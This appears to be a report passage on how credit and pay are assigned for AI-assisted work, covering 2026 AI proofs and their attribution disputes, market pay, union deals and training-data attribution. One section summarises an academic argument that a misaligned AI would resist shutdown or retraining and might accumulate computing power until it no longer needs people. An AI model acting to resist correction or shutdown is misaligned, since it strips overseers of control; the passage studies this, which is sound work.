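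The United States already protects most new drugs for five years from generic competitors that rely on the original company's trial data, whether or not the drug is patented. A longer period could reward the company for testing the molecule even without a patent, so no one would have to claim that a person conceived it.

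## Who gets the credit when AI solves a scientific problem?

Patents don't cover mathematical truths and copyright covers only the wording of a proof, so a mathematician who proves a theorem is rewarded mostly with recognition, which can lead to jobs, grants and prizes. Scientists mostly give each other credit by putting names on papers and citing earlier work, and no court or government office awards it.

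Readers can also see from the names on a paper who has to answer for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks every author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. Someone who only raised the money or corrected the English goes in the acknowledgments instead.

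### Why journals don't list AI as an author

By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, at least four papers and preprints had named it as an author. Editors soon ruled this out. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a paper and, because it isn't a legal person, can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. The medical editors adopted the same rule later in 2023 and told authors to disclose how they had used AI. The journal *Science* at first banned AI-written text. Since November 2023 it has allowed such text with disclosure, but it still doesn't allow AI authors.

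These reasons concern responsibility, so they would apply even if the AI had supplied every idea in the paper. They also don't make the person who typed the prompt an author. Under a strict reading of the medical editors' conditions, a paper has no author if an AI did the research and no person contributed substantially, much as an invention that no person conceived has no inventor. In practice, journals rely on what the people submitting a paper tell them.

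### The Riemann hypothesis and the $1 million prize

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), but no paper explained the proof.

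Alpöge says he began with an easier version of the setting and steered the work towards a version that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end of the proof and wrote that its work in the final stretch amazed him. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Even if the account is accurate, we can't tell from it what either could have done alone.

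Weak evidence suggests that the human guidance mattered. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes running a powerful internal model on every open Millennium Prize problem, including this one, in early September, and reports a solution to only one. But that was a different model, and OpenAI soon moved its agents off the other problems.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the Institute approves on expert advice. At least two years must then pass, whether or not AI was involved, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day Alpöge announced it, he couldn't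 have received the prize before 20 November 2028.

The Clay Mathematics Institute also wants people to understand the proof. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Institute calls the announcement historic but expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The written rules require general acceptance and don't list understanding as a separate condition, but the Institute treats understanding as the source of that acceptance. This seems reasonable for a proof too long for anyone to read.

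The Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that it hadn't decided who would get the money and that the "rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (quoted in Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules allow an award to "one person" or to several solvers "or their heirs". As in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the mention of heirs suggests that whoever wrote the rules had humans in mind, but the Institute alone decides how to interpret them. It may award nothing if it can't settle whose solution it is.

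The Clay Mathematics Institute can also share a Millennium Prize with people whose earlier published insights were crucial. The only prize awarded so far was for the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman turned down the money in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, who had developed the method he used, deserved as much credit.

Alpöge hasn't said whether he would claim the prize, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also quotes Bridson as saying that mathematicians care less about the money than about the beauty of the subject and fair recognition.

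### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its energy stays finite throughout. The official problem has four versions, and the proof settles the two that allow such a force.

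OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, along with some easier problems. About 100 agents took roughly 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations (for a fluid without viscosity) with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars", which is more than the prize pays.

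Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years on the general approach, which is to find outside forces that make a fluid's motion break down, but their forces weren't smooth enough for the prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge used Claude and Codex to extend this approach to smooth forces for the Euler equations. They announced their result 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own, according to Quanta Magazine. Buckmaster credited the basic ideas to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

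The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) likewise says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites them. But OpenAI's public announcement didn't mention them, so most people who heard the news would never learn of their work.

Buckmaster also published a statement about his private talks with Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led them for the company. Bubeck disputes parts of it. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts and notes that no independent process has tested either.

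| Subject | What the public record supports | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI started | It had heard rumours that turned out to concern Buckmaster and Alpöge | Whether it knew anything about their method |
| The human part in OpenAI's proof | Staff chose the problems, divided the agents and passed ideas between groups | Whether this was "very little human input", as Bubeck first described it |
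| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck said it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic | Whether he wanted Alpöge's name off the pair's own work, which he denies |
| Buckmaster's career | Bubeck asked why he would risk it, and has apologised for the wording | Whether the remark was a threat |
| The pair's unpublished drafts | Buckmaster says they put them into Codex | Whether those drafts helped train OpenAI's model |

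The last row is the most serious, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. At first it also said it couldn't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It has also said, more firmly, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system, according to 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*. Buckmaster says there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the drafts, but finds the method and timing highly suggestive.

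To settle this, outsiders would need to know which OpenAI plans the pair used, whether the terms allowed training on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. In *No. 025*, Torres (2026) reports another allegation, from Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, who suspect that their ChatGPT conversations fed into a different OpenAI proof.

#### A company as the only author

The manuscript *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* lists OpenAI as its only author. Large research groups normally name their members when they publish together. For example, a 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by an unnamed Belgian researcher, objects that a company's name doesn't show where the strategy came from, what the staff contributed or what the agents did. OpenAI can still correct the paper and take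 the consequences if it is wrong, but readers can't learn from the title page who can explain a particular step.

OpenAI offered a lot of credit to people who hadn't written the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge announce first, to suggest them for the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten version. Bubeck's first message to Alpöge promised the pair "all the academic accolades". Buckmaster, who hadn't seen the proof, turned the offers down. Rewriting it and taking responsibility for it could have earned him authorship under the usual customs, but he still wouldn't have been the person who found it.

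Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, Buckmaster and Alpöge may have contributed to the timing of the proof. OpenAI says the rumours about them were part of the reason it started when it did. Without the pair, the proof would probably have come later, although it used none of their mathematics. This counts as a contribution under the definition used here, but scientists do not customarily give authorship for it.

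Reacting to a rumour was less clearly wrong. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), argues that people should discuss competition separately from attribution and confidentiality. Mathematicians have always raced each other, he says, and some have taken ideas they heard in private. He excuses neither that nor OpenAI's alleged conduct. His distinction is useful because a company can race fairly and still fail to credit earlier work. But most human rivals can't put 10,000 agents on a problem within days of hearing that someone else is close.

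#### The Fields medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published an open letter describing a "severe misalignment" between the aims of AI companies and those of their field. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that they argue mathematics exists to advance human understanding as well as solve problems, and that mass-produced proofs endanger the human culture that does this.

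The letter also says that companies often rush out solutions without writing them up properly or citing related work, and that this raises serious questions about attribution and plagiarism. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had already warned in June that AI threatens the system of attribution, according to TNW's *The world’s mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*.

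The complaint about haste is easier to support than the one about plagiarism. Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers were also rushed, and Buckmaster apologised for their quality, blaming outside pressure. The letter doesn't show that OpenAI copied anybody's unpublished work, and the signatories' medals don't give them first-hand knowledge of what happened.

### Two proofs that human experts reworked or reviewed

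A case from theoretical computer science went differently. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve it for *n* numbers grows essentially as *n*², and that the time needed to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network grows essentially as *n*³. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The savings are tiny, but many other results had relied on the assumptions.

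An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up. This fits the custom of authorship quite well, since two named experts reworked the argument and can answer for it. The note matters as much as the byline because their names alone would give readers the wrong idea of where the proof came from.

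In the same month, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it relies on.

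The committee could accept the proof and criticise how credit was given because these are separate judgments. Lean checks whether each step follows, so missing citations don't affect the result. Torres reports that the mathematician Olga Holtz made the same point about Navier–Stokes.

### Describing contributions part by part

Many journals already publish a statement of what each author did. A common standard, CRediT, has 14 roles, including conceptualisation, software, validation and writing the original draft. Someone who mainly checked the results can therefore get credit for validation. But the roles are for people on the author list, so they don't cover an AI or somebody whose earlier paper supplied the main idea.

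*From Formulation to Articulation*, the guidance for information theory that advises against percentages, proposes a fuller description in four stages:

- Formulation covers whether a person or an AI came up with the question.
- Solution covers how the AI took part, from answering a prompt to running as a team of agents.
- Verification has grades for the reasoning: no complete check, a check by the authors or their collaborators, a check by an independent expert, and a formal proof in a system such as Lean. Numerical calculations get a separate grade.
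- Articulation covers how far people wrote or reworked the explanation.

The guidance treats who produced an argument and whether anyone has checked it as separate questions. A key step supplied by an AI is still the AI's contribution after a person checks it. If nobody checks that step, the whole proof counts as unchecked, even if a person wrote the rest.

Describing how each result was produced works well for papers with mixed origins. In one paper, AI systems proved the main theorem under the authors' direction, while the authors took a larger part in extending it, so the guidance describes the two results separately. Such descriptions also show differences that bylines don't. One author stated that he had independently verified every statement and proof in his papers, while another said he didn't fully understand the proof he had released.

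The main weakness is that the descriptions depend on what authors disclose. The guidance classifies 24 results, and people posed the question in every case. For 11 of them, there was too little public information to classify how the AI took part in finding the solution. For nine, there was too little to establish how the reasoning had been checked.

Authors may also distort how much the human or the AI contributed. People applying for copyright or a patent have a reason to exaggerate the human part, while a company advertising its model has a reason to exaggerate the AI's. Bubeck's phrase "very little human input" may be fair if it refers to the mathematics, since he says nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, but it leaves out the people who managed the search. If authors had to describe the human input to both the mathematics and the search, their statements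 would be harder to misread.

Even honest statements would settle only some of the 2026 disputes:

| Case | What a good statement could describe | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's guidance and Claude's suggestions | Whether guiding an AI earns the prize |
| Navier–Stokes | The staff's decisions, the agents' work and the earlier human programme | Whether the pair's drafts influenced the model |
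| 3SUM and shortest paths | The model's proof and the authors' improvements | How much credit the improvements deserve |
| Yang–Mills | The earlier work the proof depends on | How much credit that work deserves |

The guidance does not cover how to divide credit or most questions about who first had an idea. It is therefore a poor fit for the Yang–Mills complaint, which ordinary citation rules already cover and which could have been avoided by following them. In the Navier–Stokes case, a record of the agents' work could show which published papers they read, but not whether a model had been trained on an unpublished draft.

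According to the guidance, as AI makes discoveries easier, scientists may give less credit for the discovery and more for posing the question, checking the answer and explaining it. So far, the people who check answers don't seem to get much credit. Mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology wrote in an open letter that verifying and repairing AI companies' results is done without pay, credit or acknowledgment, 华尔街见闻 reports.

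The Clay prize rules provide for people who solve a problem and people whose earlier insights made the solution possible, but don't mention people who later make it understandable. After Perelman posted his proof, several teams spent years writing out the details, and the Clay Institute offered the prize to him alone. Mathematicians who turn 17 million lines of Lean into something a person can follow would supply the understanding the Institute is waiting for, with no promise of a share of the $1 million.

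## Who is paid for the AI's part, and what is left for the person?

Essential work can still pay badly, because market pay depends mostly on what each side could get elsewhere. A client won't pay a consultant much more than another equally good consultant would charge, however much their checking adds to the report.

### Who keeps the difference

Suppose the finished report is worth $1,000 to the client, using the AI costs $5, and the consultant could earn $190 from other work in the same hours. The client could also use the AI directly and get an unchecked report worth $700. How the value is divided then depends on who has competitors.

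| Situation | AI company | Consultant | Client keeps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Many AI companies and many able consultants | $5 | $190 | $805 |
| Many AI companies, and several clients bidding for one consultant | $5 | $300 | $695 |
| The same, but a report is useless unless a person approves it | $5 | $995 | $0 |
| One AI company and many consultants | $800 | $190 | $10 |

In the first row, competition lowers the price of the report to $195. If the client buys through a consulting firm and still pays $1,000, the firm keeps the $805 difference until a rival undercuts it.

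The second row stops at $300 because a client who skips the consultant still gets a $700 report for $5. A consultant with several clients bidding can therefore earn the full marginal contribution, but no more. A single client and a single consultant would settle between $190 and $300.

The third row has the approval rule that raised the consultant's Shapley share from $250 to $600. In a market, the rule raises pay only if few people are allowed to approve reports. If anyone can approve them, the consultant earns $190 again.

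In the last row, the AI company can't charge more than $800, because the client could instead pay a consultant $190 for a report worth $200.

The market for AI models currently looks more like the first row than the last. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) found that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that models anyone can download cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Its data come from OpenRouter, which makes it easy to switch models, so they may overstate how readily most customers switch. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks.

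Customers don't necessarily spend less as a result. Firms move to better models as prices fall, so the average price they pay per token has stayed fairly stable, according to the same article, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which one company controls AI. Output is lower than under competition, and the company takes part of the gain as profit. But wages are less unequal, presumably because expensive AI replaces fewer people. Early on, the company's profits are smaller than the losses of the workers AI can replace, so taxing those profits wouldn't raise enough to compensate them.

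### Fees, terms of service and employers

AI companies mostly charge for use and take no share of what customers earn from the output. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer owns the output, and OpenAI transfers whatever rights it has, "if any". Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which cover schools, contain the same qualification. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, Anthropic's general commercial terms do too. In the United States, the output may have no copyright to transfer, so the customer may get only the AI company's promise not to claim the text.

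OpenAI does accept some responsibility. Its *Service terms* (2026) promise to protect customers who use its models through their own software if somebody claims that the output infringes intellectual property, with exceptions such as when the customer should have known about the problem. The promise doesn't cover mistakes, so a client who lost money because of a wrong market figure would probably turn to the consultant.

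The customer is often an employer, which ordinarily owns what its staff write and also gets the AI's output under these terms. The employee then owns neither part and gets the same salary regardless of how much the AI contributed. A freelancer normally keeps the copyright in the human part until a contract transfers it.

If the AI cuts a two-day job to two hours, the employer gains the rest of the two days, unless the employee negotiates a raise or doesn't mention the time saved.

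### What a division by cost would miss

A cryptography result from July 2026 is a good test of dividing pay by cost. HAWK, which was a candidate for a US standard, is a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one researcher and the model Claude Mythos Preview developed an attack on HAWK within a week, for roughly $100,000 of model use. The work took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The researcher gave occasional project-management guidance and wasn't a specialist in lattices, the mathematical structures HAWK relies on.

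Suppose the researcher worked all 60 hours at $150 an hour, or $9,000. A division by cost would give the researcher 8% and the model 92%. If model prices then fell by 90%, the researcher's share would rise to 47%, although neither the researcher nor the model had done anything differently.

Dividing shares by cost also ignores differences between kinds of human work. Anthropic's other result, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, cost about the same in model use. In that project, the researcher built software that let Claude find the attack by itself. Building that software is quite different from guiding a project, but two researchers who spent the same number of hours would get the same share.

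Some contributors did not charge for their work. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version of it for others to attack, and the attack used that version. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack invented no fundamentally new mathematics but extended well-known tools. Dividing credit by cost gives 0% to the people who made those tools.

Nobody bought the attack, so there is no sale price to divide either. Its main value is in exposing a weakness before anyone relied on HAWK, which could be worth far more or far less than $109,000.

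### Lower pay for people who use AI

Employees who don't mention their AI use may also be avoiding a pay cut. *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports 11 studies in which 3,846 participants decided, sometimes with real money, how much to pay workers who had or hadn't used AI. When participants divided a $1 bonus, they gave the AI user $0.35 on average and the other worker $0.65. In another study, bonuses averaged $2.28 for workers who used AI, 30% less than the $3.27 for those who didn't.

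Participants didn't cut pay for workers who had help from another person, so getting help doesn't by itself explain the cuts. A later version, *The AI Penalty* (2026), covers 13 studies and 4,956 participants and finds the same effect, but it is by the same team, so it isn't an independent replication. The cuts went along with a belief that AI users had put in less effort and weren't the source of the main ideas. Workers who did the core creative part themselves recovered most of the lost pay, and contracts that ruled out pay cuts also reduced the loss.

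Other teams have found related penalties, mostly in how people judge AI users. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. People expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and people did judge AI users that way. In one experiment, a hiring task with real money at stake, participants who didn't use AI themselves hired AI users less often. That experiment also appears in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024).

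*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed identical code. They rated the author's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the author had used AI. Some penalty may be fair, because someone who had the AI write the code contributed less to it. But the penalty was larger for women and older workers, which a smaller contribution can't explain.

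*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had workers rank 20 real profiles showing each person's accuracy and AI use, and paid them for predicting who would do best in a second job. The workers ranked people lower for relying on AI, even though they had earlier been judged for it themselves. Some of this could be sensible prediction, since 80% accuracy with little help may be a better sign of skill than 80% with a lot. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had used a language model, which is harder to explain as prediction.

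The Next Web article *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes an IT developer in India who openly credited his coding agents. His managers began to assume that the agents had done all his good work, and he thinks this stalled a promotion. This is one person's account, but it matches the experiments.

All of this may be temporary. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to colleagues who work with AI, argues that knowing whether somebody uses AI becomes less informative as everybody starts using it, and that colleagues also respond to what the person produces. In a market, though, the AI user's advantage would also shrink as everybody starts using AI.

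### Which human work keeps its value?

If AI drafts cheaply, the remaining human work could become more or less valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) explains how it could become more valuable, using a model in which a weak link reduces the value of everything else. Such models are named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Suppose a consultant's report is worth $1,000 × the quality of the drafting × the quality of the checking, with both qualities between 0 and 1. When the drafting is at 0.5, improving the checking from 0.8 to 0.9 adds $50. If an AI takes over the drafting and raises its quality to 0.9, the same improvement adds $90, and the consultant has more time for checking. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates only part of a job.

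Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that verification becomes the scarce input for the whole economy. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. Pay for any measurable task therefore falls towards the cost of the computing, however much training the task used to require. Money moves to people who can check results, prove where something came from, or insure others against errors.

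Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to do the checking. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates it trains fewer future experts. Meanwhile, current experts turn their knowledge into data that trains AI to replace them. This would make experts scarcer for a while and probably better paid.

That prediction is plausible for work that takes expertise to check, but less convincing for the $1,000 report if many people could check it. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on this difference. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job needs more expertise, and wages can rise even as employment falls. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and wages can fall. So a consultant may do well if they know the market well enough to see that $40 million can't be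 right, but one who looks up figures in a database has many competitors.

Buyers also need to recognise good checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) models what happens when telling good checking from bad would cost them more than it is worth. Suppose half the consultants check carefully, adding $300 of value, and the other half just sign, adding none. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $150. The careful consultants leave because they can earn $190 elsewhere, and the average value falls towards zero. So even if verification became the scarcest thing in the economy, people might not be able to earn a living from it.

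Firms may try to replace checkers who win high pay. In *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, Dizikes (2026) reports research finding that US firms since 1980 have often used automation to replace workers who earned a wage premium, even where this did little for productivity. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because both can miss the same errors, but a firm that wants lower wages might do it anyway.

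### Agreements that ignore the AI's share

Unions can negotiate rules for credit and pay that don't require anyone to measure the AI's share. Screenwriters in the United States did this in 2023 after a long strike. Under their agreement with the studios, AI can't be a writer, and AI-generated text doesn't count as source material when the union determines credits. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated script to rework, it must disclose that AI generated it, and it can't pay the writer less because a draft already existed. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require the writer to use it.

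Credit determines later payments, so considerable money is at stake. The Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* puts reuse payments for a one-hour episode on the biggest streaming services at $89,370 over three years. If an AI could take half the credit, the studio might save half of that.

The new agreement runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections. It also requires studios to notify the union when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay.

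These rules protect the pay for each job but not the number of jobs. A studio that used to pay four writers for successive drafts might use AI for the early ones and hire one writer at the full rate.

Actors' representatives were expected to propose in their own 2026 negotiations that producers pay a fee whenever they used a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated character. The fee was known as the "Tilly tax," after the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the producer would have paid into a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. If a human costs $10,000 and the synthetic performer costs $500, the producer would pay $10,500 to use the synthetic one. A producer would choose it only if it were worth at least $500 more to the film than the human. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter.

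The actors got a statement of intent instead. Producers say they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). The tax would have made producers pay to act on that judgment, whereas "significant" is very open to interpretation. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of voting members still approved the deal, which also raises minimum pay by 3% a year.

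### Could an AI system be paid?

AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, so they can't hold money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let future systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages if they can outperform people at most valuable work and pursue long-term goals. They argue that these rights would make people safer, and don't claim that an AI is conscious or deserves its share of the $1,000.

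The argument starts from a conflict between a company and an AI whose goals differ from the company's. The company will want to switch off or retrain the AI, and the AI will have reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. In an example with made-up numbers, each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1 instead of 3.

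Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off isn't credible, because people could break it later. A treaty against mutual destruction isn't credible either, because no court would be left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a cancer drug. Suppose many such deals add 5 to each side's gain from peace. Peace is then worth 8 to each side, while a surprise attack on a peaceful partner is still worth 4, so neither side wants to attack.

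Even with those numbers, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (1 instead of 0), so trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights would not solve every problem and see them as a foundation for legal duties on AI systems.

The plan depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could still trade even if AI became better at everything. If an hour of computing earns $1,000 in drug research, it would be wasteful to use it on a job that a person will do for $50. Some trade would therefore continue, but the wage might be too low to live on and would fall further if computing became abundant.

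An AI could also use its earnings to buy more computing power and stay peaceful only until it no longer needed anybody. Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have these rights without being human. But people run corporations, and courts can punish those people.

It is also unclear who would hold the money. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model, and if the copies competed for work, their pay would fall to roughly the cost of running them, which is close to the $5 the AI company gets now. The developer could also train the model to hand its income back. Preventing that would mean limiting the developer's power to retrain the model, which the developer needs to correct a model with dangerous goals.

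## Can an AI output be traced to the people whose work trained the model?

This report has so far treated the people whose work trained the model as one party. Paying them means splitting that party's money among perhaps millions of writers, artists and programmers, whose work influenced any particular output to very different degrees. Data attribution methods estimate how much particular training data influenced a model or one of its outputs.

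The ideal test is to train the model again without one newspaper's articles and see how much less likely the new model is to produce the consultant's draft. That difference is the newspaper's marginal contribution. But two newspapers that carried the same agency story would both score close to zero, because removing either one leaves the story in the training data. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a newspaper's marginal contribution over every group of other sources. Researchers call the result Data Shapley.

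Data Shapley needs a separately trained model for every possible group of data sources, and 20 sources make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, groups. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports that training the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, took about four days on one chip. At that rate, training a model for every group on the same chip would take about 11,500 years. Training is also partly random, so two models trained on identical data differ, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of one author's work.

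### Estimates that avoid retraining

Wang, Mittal and colleagues track how much each training text contributes during a single training run. A model learns in many small steps, and at each one the training software calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to better predict a batch of texts. The gradient describes this adjustment. If a training text and an output have similar gradients, learning from the text also made the output more likely.

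The text's credit for one step is the step size multiplied by the dot product of the text's gradient and the output's gradient. In a model with two parameters, a text with gradient (2, 1) and an output with gradient (3, −1) have a dot product of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, which is positive, so the text helped. The text's total credit is the sum of its credit from each step. Because each step is small, the combined effect of the texts in a batch is close to the sum of their separate effects, so there is no need to test every combination of texts.

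On GPT-2, the simple version estimated the effect of a training step to within 10% and barely slowed training. A version that also accounts for overlap between texts was accurate to within 4% but about doubled the training time. The method is hard to use for royalties because it requires the output before training starts, and customers produce their outputs afterwards. A developer could save copies of the model during training and use them to approximate the scores later.

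Influence functions instead use the finished model to estimate how an output's probability would change if one training text had counted slightly more. The score is the output's gradient × *H*⁻¹ × the text's gradient, where *H* describes the curvature of the training error around the finished model. *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a language model, and practical methods such as EK-FAC, TRAK and LoGra approximate it.

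Researchers can now run these methods on fairly large models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. But it traces outputs to the example conversations used to refine those models, not to the much larger body of text they were first trained on. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and scored only a sample of the training text because scoring all of it would have taken too much computation.

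Similarity search ignores the model's parameters and looks for training texts that resemble the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches trillions of training tokens for word-for-word matches. A match proves that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model learned anything from it. Small edits also break matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer code snippets first after the variables were renamed.

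Wang, Mittal and colleagues compared the approaches on rewritten text. One example was a new story on a similar topic to a Wikipedia article about a musician, but with none of the article's wording. Among some 320,000 training texts, their method ranked the original article about 142nd on average, while an influence function ranked it 292nd and word matching ranked it 20,917th. They conclude that authors may deserve royalties even for outputs that look nothing like their work.

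### Do the methods find the right source?

With ordinary training data, nobody knows which documents a model learned a given fact from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, got around this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on documents containing facts they had made up, so it could have learned those facts only from those documents. If the model learned a fact from 50 documents, a perfect attribution method would rank those 50 highest.

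TRAK, an influence method, found the source document about 90% of the time when one document taught each fact, but found under 10% of the source documents when 50 did. EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's success rate almost to zero. Plain word matching did better than any of the influence methods, though the made-up facts had unusual names that made matching easy.

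The main cause was that only a few words in each document carried the fact, and the standard methods averaged over the whole document. They also gave almost no weight to words the model had learned to predict confidently, even when those words stated the fact. Correcting both problems raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The correction for confident words also helped on an outside benchmark, where retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest cut the model's accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% before the correction.

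The methods are improving quickly, but they performed worst on information that appears in many documents, and most of the information a model learns is of this kind. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using them for copyright or credit.

### The Shapley Royalty Share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, proposed a complete payment rule, the Shapley Royalty Share. It works like this:

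1. A customer generates an output and keeps it.
2. For every group of copyright owners, the developer trains a model on public-domain data plus that group's works.
3. The group's value is the logarithm of the probability that its model would produce the same output, minus the same figure for a model trained on public-domain data alone.
4. The Shapley formula turns the groups' values into a value for each owner.
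5. Owners with negative values get nothing, and the others split the royalty money in proportion to their values.

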